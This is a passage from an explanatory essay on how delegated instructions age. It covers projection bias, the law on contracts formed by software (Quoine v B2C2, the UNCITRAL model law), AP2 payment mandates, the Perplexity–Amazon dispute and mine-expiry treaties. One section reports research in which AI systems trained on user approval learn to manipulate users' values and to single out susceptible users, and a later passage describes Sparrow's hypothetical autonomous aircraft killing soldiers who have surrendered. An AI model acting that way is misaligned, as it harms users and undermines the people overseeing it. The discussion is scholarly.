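If the hungry–hungry figure (78%) and the full–full figure (26%) show what people really want at those times, hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full adjusted most of the way, to 42%. Applying the formula loosely to these percentages gives an α of about 0.3 for them and 0.4 for full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry.

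The pattern also appears in real purchases. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimated in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return cold-weather items ordered on a day that was 30°F colder. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) studied more than 40 million vehicle sales in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. One of the researchers told LA Weekly that a 20-degree rise in temperature could increase convertible sales by more than 8 percent. Projection bias may not be the whole explanation, since sunshine also draws attention to convertibles and makes people impatient to drive one.

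Acland and Levy's *Naiveté, projection bias, and habit formation in gym attendance* (2015) reported that paying people to exercise created a habit they had not foreseen. A later *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* found errors in the estimates, and the corrected figures did not confirm the habit. Still, the snack and catalogue results suggest that an assistant should be wary of a permanent instruction that someone gives when angry, hungry or newly in love.

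### A model in which the system can change the user

In the cases so far, the user's values changed without the system's influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when an AI system can change them, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice ends up content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

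Researchers usually describe such a system as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. The aim of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. R stays the same throughout, so using this model means assuming that the user's values never change.

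Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the user judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the system's action affects the next state of both the world and the user. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Treating θ as part of the state of the world would help a system predict how the user will change, but it would not settle which R_θ to use for scoring.

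In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100. No policy is best by both standards, and the researchers call such a case normatively ambiguous.

They compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

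| Objective | Whose values score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at that step | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can trap users in old values or lead them into a life they hate |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would probably have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve their values further, and can still influence them |
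| Constrained real-time | The user's at that step, provided the system does not alter how the user's values develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The user's at that step, with no regard for later steps | Can still reward quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | Those of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and the system may still influence the user |
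| ParetoUD | Those of every state the user could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Under the real-time objective, the system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time after that. It is ahead from the third step, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a user can change once and never change back. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

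A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that ignores later effects would choose it.

The final objective is even more permissive. It counts only Bob's last opinion, so one step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues liken it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. Training then also rewards flattery that wins over the person comparing the answers.

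Scoring every outcome by the user's initial values can still reward an assistant for changing the user's values, even though satisfying new values adds nothing to its score. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers by chance, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him again. This objective can also drive people away from their original values. Derek, in an example adapted from Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

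The natural shifts objective is meant to avoid both problems by estimating how the user would have developed without the system. It still fails Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The constrained version forbids any departure from the user's natural development, so it would forbid a therapy chatbot from changing how a patient thinks, even though that may be the reason for using one.

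ParetoUD is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function that the user could come to have, however unlikely. Among the policies that pass, they choose one that nobody could improve under one of these reward functions without making it worse under another. A language tutor might pass, if the pupil would be glad of the lessons both before and after learning the language. But for Bob only inaction passes, and the same would be true for many requests that matter to people.

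No formula seems likely to avoid this choice between too much influence and too little, because good and bad influence can produce the same scores. A child who hates her first piano lesson and loves every later one could have exactly the same scores as Bob, yet few people would object to the lessons. To tell the cases apart, someone has to judge whether the change came about legitimately, and the model contains no information about that.

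The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows how the user will change and what each self will want. Carroll and colleagues reply that this makes the problem worse than it looks, because it remains even with perfect knowledge. They also need a baseline in which the system does nothing, which is hard to define for an assistant that someone has used daily for years.

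Later experiments suggest that the incentive is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. Good average behaviour can therefore hide manipulation of a few users, though the experiments do not show how often assistants change the values of real people.

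### When to ask again

An assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking the user before it acts. But questions take time and patience, and people who get too many may start approving everything without reading it. A simple rule is to ask whenever p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the user has changed their mind, L is the loss if the assistant acts wrongly, and c is the burden of asking.

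Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance the donor no longer wants to make the annual payment of 400 euros, and that being asked is as bad for the donor as losing 5 euros. The expected loss from paying without asking is 0.05 × 400 = 20 euros, so it is better to ask. Asking is worse only when the chance that the donor has changed their mind is below 5/400, or 1.25%.

The chance that the donor has changed their mind grows with time. If they have a steady 5% chance of doing so each year, it is 1 − 0.95^t after t years.

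| Time since the donor last confirmed | Chance of a changed mind | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | €1.71 | No |
| 3 months | 1.3% | €5.10 | Yes, just |
| 1 year | 5% | €20 | Yes |
| 5 years | 23% | €90 | Yes |

The assistant should therefore ask before each December's payment, unless the donor has confirmed it within about the last three months. If the payment were only 40 euros, the assistant could wait more than two and a half years after a confirmation before asking again. But small monthly payments need a different calculation, because one question could prevent a whole series of unwanted payments.

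Assuming a steady rate of change is a simplification, because Quoidbach and colleagues found that older people reported less change, and losing a job could alter someone's priorities within a week. The assistant also should not rely on the donor's own estimate of p. If the true chance is 5% but the donor puts it at 1%, the expected loss appears to be only 4 euros and the assistant never asks. A single answer may also be unreliable, since the donor may reply on a bad day, so it would be sensible to ask twice, some weeks apart, before a large or irreversible act.

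A waiting period could also soften the donor's original instruction to refuse any later request to stop. The assistant might hold the next payment and cancel the arrangement if the donor still wants to stop a month later. That protects the commitment from a passing mood without letting an instruction given at 25 permanently overrule the same donor, still competent, at 45. The charity loses little, because a donor who regrets stopping can start again. The Russian's wife has a harder decision, since the peasants may never get another chance at the land.

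The rule fails if the assistant caused the change. The calculation treats p as a fact about the donor that the assistant can only estimate, but an assistant that influences the donor can also change p. Suppose its daily conversations keep the donor enthusiastic about the charity, and p falls from 5% to 1%. Under the rule, the assistant then has no reason to ask the donor, regardless of whether it persuaded them with good arguments or by hiding bad news about how the charity spends its money.

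Asking does not solve the problem either. If the assistant has talked the donor out of caring about animals, the donor will say "stop", and under the rule that will count as a saving of 400 euros. By the donor's values a year earlier, the assistant has caused a loss and then obtained permission for it. Asking more often could make matters worse, because repeated questions can wear someone down.

A better check would come from outside the assistant. The developer could compare the assistant's users with similar non-users to see whether their values are drifting apart. Before a large payment or cancellation, a relative or an independent service could ask the donor whether to proceed and show them the reasons they gave at the start. The donor's present answer should normally still prevail, but they would have a chance to notice what had changed and why.

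If nobody makes such checks and the assistant does manipulate the donor, it would be unfair to blame the donor for agreeing. The developer chose what to reward in training before the donor gave any instruction, so tracing leads to that choice, at least if the developer knew of the risk or should have known. Carroll and colleagues point out that developers also face strong commercial pressures that often conflict with users' well-being.

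## Trades and purchases concluded by software

When software makes a contract, the other party may have relied on what the software did and may refuse to undo it. Courts then have to decide whether the contract binds people who did not know about it when their software made it. The fullest judicial discussion of this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

### Thirteen trades around midnight

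Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, so it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that it made about 98% of the market-making trades. A program set Quoine's offers based on prices on other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, so it could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert for such failures was switched off, so nobody noticed. Over the next six days, trading used up the remaining offers.

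Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed Ether from Quoine. The exchange's system continually estimated what it would cost them to buy back the Ether they owed, based on current offers on the exchange. Because hardly any offers were left, the estimate was enormous, and the system wrongly treated them as customers who might be unable to repay. It then bought Ether for them at the best available price without contacting them first, as its designers had intended in such cases.

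Maxime Boonen, a director of the trading company B2C2, had designed its software to calculate prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades around midnight on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange's system did not check whether the buyers could pay, and Pulsar, one of the buyers, spent about 3,000 Bitcoin when it had about 13.5.

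At 6.15 the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the transfers, although under its terms a filled order was "irreversible". A notice on its website reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that Quoine had not drawn users' attention to it well enough to make it part of the contract. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and, by four judges to one, on appeal. The trial judge would not order Quoine to hand over the Bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since the trades, and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

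Apart from the program with the outdated password, the software worked as its designers had intended. Boonen had chosen the fallback price, and the exchange bought at the best price on offer with no upper limit. The trades fell within what people had authorised, although that authorisation was far wider than anyone on the buyers' side had imagined.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. People usually cannot escape a contract by showing that they misunderstood it, because the other side had no way of knowing. But a contract is void in Singapore if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a court may also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

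In this case, nobody on either side knew of a mistake when the contracts formed. If the court had considered only what people knew at that moment, no one who traded by software could ever be held responsible for exploiting a mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, said that this could not be correct. They also thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as having known about a mistake that someone else would later make.

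The majority examined the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had set it to do, so the judges could infer his reasons from its output. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit that. A programmer can fail this test without foreseeing the particular mistake. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract forms, so a trader who learns of a fault on the exchange and leaves the program running to profit from it would also fail.

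The majority found that Boonen had not known of the buyers' mistake. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had lowered it twice, first to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. He thought trades at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The majority said that to know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They also thought it was the wrong kind of mistake, because it was about whether the exchange would work and not about a term of the buyers' contract with B2C2.

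Quoine had proposed a different test, imagining the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs bind them to trades, and had not bargained for a chance to review the result first.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had already answered that question in his early-morning email. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not believe that traders had agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produced. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the rules of equity, which can protect innocent third parties. Quoine's carelessness did not change his view, since a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing.

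Both approaches have drawbacks. The majority's test favours a programmer who never thinks about when a strange price might apply over one who works it out. The words "should have known" reduce this problem, but they did not help Quoine. Mance's test allows people to undo trades with hindsight, which causes difficulty in a fast market. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent cancellation, but such sales might do so in another case.

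The disagreement resembles the one over spring guns. The California court in *Ceballos* objected that a gun cannot reconsider, and Mance wanted the law to supply the judgement that the absent traders would have used. The majority had a good answer, because everyone who used the exchange had agreed to trade by machine, unlike the boy at the garage door, who had made no agreement. That answer is most convincing for professionals who write their own trading programs. It is weaker for Pulsar and Tomita, since the exchange's system placed their orders, and weaker still for a shopper who has clicked through an app's terms.

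### When nobody chose the price

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The majority relied on this when they traced the trades back to Boonen's reasons. The trial judge had expected the law to develop as disputes arose, particularly over artificial intelligence that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

Suppose a shopping agent built on a language model finds a $2,000 laptop listed at $20 and orders ten. No programmer wrote a rule about laptops. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and the buyer asked for something cheap, but none of them knew about the listing. Tracing the order back would lead to the model's training and its billions of numerical settings, not to a person who had decided that $20 was a good price.

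Determinism may not be quite the right dividing line, because engineers can make some AI models give the same answer every time to the same question without anybody having chosen that answer. Boonen had picked the number 10 and could explain why in the witness box, which helped the court more than the program's determinism did.

Some of the majority's reasoning could still apply to AI. The majority was willing to consider the knowledge of whoever runs the program as well as whoever wrote it. A firm that discovers its agent is searching for pricing errors, and leaves it running for that reason, would therefore have the relevant knowledge. So would a developer who deliberately trained an agent to exploit obvious errors, even without knowing which shops would make them.

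Unlike the software in *Quoine*, an AI agent might record in its log that the price was probably a mistake and that it should order quickly. Mance had to imagine an informed trader, but this log would show that the software had recognised the error before the contract formed. Under agency law, a human agent's knowledge often counts as the principal's. But Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an instrument has no knowledge to pass on. It would be strange if the buyer could keep the laptops because only the software had noticed the mistake.

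### Attributing the act to the user

Legislation has mostly dealt with the easier questions of whether a contract made by software is valid and whose contract it is. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every US state has adopted, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. Despite the name, these are tools, not agents in the legal sense. Section 10 lets an individual undo certain errors made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, if the system gave no chance to correct the error. Because the section refers to an individual's own error, it does not clearly help someone whose software made the mistake.

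In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

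Article 8, which is optional even for countries that enact the rest, limits what the other party can do with an unexpected action. The other party may not rely on it if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

This would help the shop that listed its laptops at $20. The shop's pricing software made the offer, so under article 7 the offer is the shop's. But a buyer could reasonably be expected to know that the shop did not mean it, and a court could reach that conclusion without finding a programmer who had foreseen the error.

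Article 8 would be harder to apply to *Quoine*. Pulsar's co-founder testified that the firm had never contemplated trades so far from the market price, and the judge believed him. But article 8 does not specify when B2C2 had to know this. If the relevant time is when the contract formed, B2C2 could probably keep the benefit of the trades. If it is when B2C2 tried to enforce them, Boonen's email would count heavily against the company. It is also arguable whether Pulsar or Quoine was "using" the system that placed the orders.

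Businesses can settle some of this in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer draft terms that the European Law Institute is developing with UNCITRAL and has not yet approved. They give three possible definitions of an unexpected outcome, and the choice between them could have decided *Quoine*:

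| An outcome is unexpected if it | Likely result for the 13 trades |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes set in the contract | Depends on whether the contract included, say, a maximum gap from the market price |
| was not one that the parties could reasonably expect from such a system | Probably unexpected |
| departs from the settings or objectives that the user chose | Probably not unexpected, because the trading programs followed their settings |

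The draft also lets the parties list which systems they may use. Under one option, a party that uses any other system still bears the legal effects of that system's actions, must compensate the other side for losses, and may lose the right to argue that the outcome was unexpected. In the earlier example, the manager's vendor replaced the model behind the payment software midweek. If the contract named the old version, the manager might be using an unapproved system by Friday without knowing it.

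The institute adopted separate principles on digital assistants for consumers in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe these as much broader than the Model Law because they also cover the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant. Both texts are models for legislation, and the drafters expect lawmakers to take some time to act on them.

### How an agent's authority ends

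Attribution rules determine whose act a trade or purchase was, but they do little to settle whether the person who authorised it still wanted it. Ordinary agency law deals with this by ending the agent's authority when certain events occur. In most cases, though, the authority ends only once the agent knows of the event, and a program may not detect it at all.

| What ends the authority | Would a purchasing program notice? |
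|---|---|
| The principal revokes it | Only if the cancellation reaches the program or a system that it checks |
| The principal dies | Not unless someone tells it |
| The principal loses capacity | Very unlikely |
| Circumstances change so that the principal would no longer agree | Only if the change affects a condition it checks, although an AI agent might infer more |
| An agreed period runs out | Yes, if its clock is right |

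An AI agent with access to its user's email could easily come across messages of condolence to the family after the user dies. A human agent who read them would have notice of the death and would have to stop. If the software reads them and goes on buying, the estate could reasonably argue that the authority had ended, while the shop could reply that no person knew. The same difficulty arose with the log about the laptops. A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by programming the agent to stop and contact someone whenever it finds signs that its user has died or can no longer manage their affairs.

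Older common law was harsher on agents. In the English case of *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit for a client who, unknown to them, had become insane. The court held that their authority had already ended and ordered them to pay the other side's costs, because they had implicitly promised that they had authority. This rule gave the other side someone to claim from. A program cannot make such a promise or pay if it turns out to be false, so a similar rule for software would have to make a company liable.

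European lawyers sometimes treat purchases by AI agents like purchases by human agents. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, writes that the user is bound only by purchases within the authority they gave, unless the seller can rely on the appearance of wider authority. If a user allows an agent to spend €100 and it agrees to pay €130, the user would not normally have to pay, and any claim would be against the company that supplied the tool. Under article 7 of the Model Law, however, the purchase is attributed to the user even though it was unexpected.

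The two approaches give more similar results if the seller can see the limit. Rida explains that the EU's digital identity wallets could carry a certificate stating that an agent may buy goods worth up to €100 for a named person. A shop that had read the certificate could hardly claim to believe that the agent had authority to spend €130, and article 8 might also prevent the shop from relying on the order. If the shop cannot find out the limit, however, the agency approach tends to protect the buyer, while attribution to the user tends to protect the shop.

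### Signing for a purchase in advance

Online payment systems mostly assume that a person clicks "buy". AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an attempt to replace that click with a record that shops and banks can check. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups will keep developing it.

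The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed files that reveal any tampering. The shop receives a checkout mandate, which specifies what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate, which specifies what it may spend. If the buyer will be away, both begin as open mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. The agent first presents its interpretation of the buyer's request. The buyer confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint, on a screen that does not depend on a language model. When the agent later finds a suitable product, it signs closed mandates for that order and presents them with the open ones.

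One of the documentation's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Suppose that on 1 December the buyer signs mandates for one pair of a particular model, from either of two named shops, for less than $100 in total. The mandates expire at the end of 15 December.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A named shop offers the shoes for $95 on 6 December | Accepted |
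| A named shop offers them for $104 | Rejected, over the limit |
| The agent adds $4 socks to the $95 shoes | Rejected, socks not authorised |
| A third shop offers the shoes for $85 | Rejected, shop not authorised |
| A named shop offers them for $95 on 20 December | Rejected, mandates expired |
| The buyer loses interest on 5 December but tells nobody, and the $95 offer appears the next day | Accepted |
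| The buyer dies on 5 December, and the $95 offer appears the next day | Accepted unless someone has blocked the payment |

The shop checks the items and whether it is on the list. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment conditions. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, these can include a budget, a range of dates and limits on how often the agent may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for these checks, even if the shop uses AI for other things. The agent may search in unpredictable ways, but it should not be able to pay for anything outside the limits. If Quoine's customers had been able to set a maximum price that the exchange had to check, the 13 trades would not have happened.

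Some wishes are harder to put in this form. In another of the documentation's examples, a buyer wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number and the price, but somebody has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable seats. If a shop is unsure whether it can meet the request, it can require the human buyer to come back and confirm.

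The protocol is designed to base payments on proof of what the user intended. A signed mandate is good evidence of what the buyer wanted when they signed, but it cannot show that they still want it when the agent pays. The specification limits this risk by recommending the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. In the documentation's technical example, the open mandate lasts an hour, and the agent signs the order for a $199 pair of shoes 19 seconds after the mandate begins.

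Someone waiting for a price to fall needs a much longer mandate. By the same calculation as for the charity donor, a buyer with a 1% chance of losing interest each day has about a 13% chance of losing interest within two weeks, and about 26% within 30 days. A longer mandate gives the agent more time to find a bargain but makes it more likely that the buyer will no longer want the item. For expensive purchases, signing several short mandates in turn would be sensible, since the buyer has to decide again at each renewal.

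In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the buyer approved and what the agent ordered, but the protocol leaves it to payment networks and the law to decide who should bear the loss. Version 0.2 does not cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. Other companies are building similar systems. Wu mentions a standard from OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe, and a Shopify service that lets agents find products and check out in its merchants' shops.

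### Stopping the payment

Existing law gives people some rights to stop payments they have authorised in advance, but legislators designed these rights for subscriptions and bills. In the United States, rules under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act let consumers stop a preauthorised transfer from a bank account by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. They can tell the bank by telephone, but it may ask for written confirmation within 14 days.

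However, the rule covers only transfers that recur at substantially regular intervals. It would cover a monthly payment that an agent had set up, but not the shoe purchase. The agent will buy the shoes on whichever day the price falls, so there is no scheduled date from which to count back three days.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, payers can withdraw consent to a single payment until the payment order becomes irrevocable. They can also withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later ones then count as unauthorised. They can generally cancel a direct debit until the end of the business day before the money is due to leave the account. They can't revoke a payment made through a shop, as card payments usually are, after giving the shop their consent.

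It is unclear how this last rule applies to an open mandate. Consent might date from 1 December, when the buyer signs the conditions, or from 6 December, when the agent places an order under them. If the earlier date counts, the buyer could lose the right to revoke before there is a purchase to revoke. The later date seems more sensible, because on 1 December there is no definite transaction to consent to and the shop has not relied on anything.

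The directive also lets payers claim a refund within eight weeks of a payment that the shop initiated, if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. An open mandate often meets the first condition, but a buyer who set a limit of €100 could hardly call a charge of €95 unexpected. A change of mind is not grounds for this refund.

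EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone whose software agent bought shoes they no longer want can send them back. This right does not cover leisure events on a fixed date, so the buyer would have to keep concert tickets. There is therefore more reason to design an agent to ask the buyer again before it buys tickets.

### A permission that the buyer cannot give

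An agent that stays within its mandate may still need someone else's permission. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. In late 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and then sued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law.

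On 9 March 2026 a federal district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. It held that the users' permission was probably not enough, because Amazon had refused permission. The court followed a 2016 case in which Power Ventures had Facebook users' permission to reach their data, but Facebook had told the company to stay out. The appeals court held that Power Ventures needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

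The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon suspended the ban, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported. It cancelled the ban on 4 August. Because the assistant ran in the browser on the user's own computer and Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, the judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help. Since Perplexity was probably not accessing Amazon, they did not have to decide whether it had authorisation.

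Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision sent the case back to the district court and did not overrule *Power Ventures*. A user's permission therefore still does not count as the website's permission, although a company whose software works like Comet may not need the website's permission under this law.

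The judges left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. Wu notes that agents increasingly run on their providers' computers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does. Two people could give the same instruction and receive the same goods, yet only one of the agents' providers might be breaking the law. Wu would prefer courts to presume that an agent carrying out a user's task shares the user's right of access, unless the provider uses the visit for its own purposes.

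This would spare companies a risk of prosecution that depends on where their software runs. It also fits agency law, which limits an agent's authority to the principal's purposes. However, a shop may not want even an agent that acts solely for the buyer's purposes, and the buyer's instructions cannot change that. Wu accepts that shops have legitimate interests but thinks they should protect those interests in other ways, such as blocking the software or enforcing their terms of service.

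That seems right for a criminal statute, but a customer who has agreed not to use AI agents still breaks that agreement by using one, however carefully they have limited what it may do. Wu points out that Amazon's terms allow it to close such customers' accounts, although nothing in the court record suggests that it has done so to anyone using Perplexity's assistant.

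## Mines and autonomous weapons

A naval mine is one of the oldest weapons that carry out an earlier order. A crew lays it and sails away, and it explodes when a ship touches it. Like a spring gun, a contact mine goes off regardless of who triggers it, but it can also break loose and drift, as mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 did in the waters off neutral China. The Chinese delegation at the Hague peace conference of 1907 said these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians going about their ordinary work.

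### Orders that run out

The conference responded with a convention on contact mines. It forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target.

These rules make an authorisation expire. The hour runs from when the crew lose control of the mine, not from when they lay it, which makes sense if expiry is a substitute for revocation. While the crew can still recover the mine, they can cancel their order. After that, the order has to expire automatically. The rule on anchored mines limits the scope of the order, since a mine that has slipped its mooring is no longer where the crew meant it to explode.

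The convention had large gaps. It set no fixed time by which mines that stayed anchored had to become harmless. States promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, and to warn shipping when military needs allowed. States without suitable mines could keep using their old ones until they had converted them. The convention also applied only if every country in the war had joined it.

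The mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, shows how hard it is to take back an order to lay mines. In May 1972 American aircraft dropped mines that stayed inactive for three days so that foreign ships could leave. The navy had also set many of them to destroy or deactivate themselves eventually. When the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1973, the United States no longer wanted the mines to sink ships, but announcing this did not disarm them. A protocol to the agreement required the Americans to remove, deactivate or destroy the mines, and the navy was still sweeping for them in July.

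A state may be held responsible for mines even if nobody can prove it laid them. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships.

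On land, the most detailed expiry rules are in the 1996 amended mines protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They are strictest for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

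The protocol sets no number of days for anti-vehicle mines scattered in the same way. As far as feasible, they must stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose the unit placed them for. This is closer to what a commander would want, but a mine cannot detect when its purpose has ended. If the enemy leaves on the third day, a mine with a 30-day timer stays dangerous for almost four more weeks, although it no longer serves a purpose.

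Under the protocol, soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand may use ones that never expire, provided they mark, fence and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. Instead of clearing the area, they may hand it over to another state's forces who accept responsibility for the fence and the later clearance. An army can therefore either use mines that expire, so that its order ends automatically, or keep people there to supervise them.

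Automatic expiry suits mines better than it suits defibrillators, because an army whose mines expire can lay more if it still needs them. The army loses a barrier in the meantime, which some governments regard as a serious drawback. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 went further than the protocol by banning anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, although it allows those that a soldier must detonate. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention.

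Expiry limits how long a mine can kill the wrong person, but it does not help the mine distinguish between targets. Designers have tried to add that ability too. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service around 1979, lay on the seabed, detected submarines by their sound and released a torpedo at them. A weapon like this carries out an order to attack a type of target and determines which vessel fits.

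### How everyone seems to escape blame

It is usually easy to say who is to blame for a badly placed contact mine, because someone chose the place and the mine responds to every ship in the same way. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that blame is harder to assign for machines that learn. Their behaviour depends on inputs they receive after they leave the factory, so the maker and the operator cannot, even in principle, fully predict it. As programmers write fewer explicit rules, they lose some of the control that justified holding them responsible.

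The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. If a human pilot did this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime.

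Combining the two papers gives the following argument:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a death only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
3. The programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do after it had learned from experience, and they told the buyer so.
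4. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose, and could not foresee, this target.
5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
6. Nobody else is a better candidate.
7. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for the deaths, and using the weapon is impermissible.

Only Sparrow concludes from the responsibility gap that using autonomous weapons is unethical. Matthias thought that society would not realistically give up learning machines, and so would have to face the gap.

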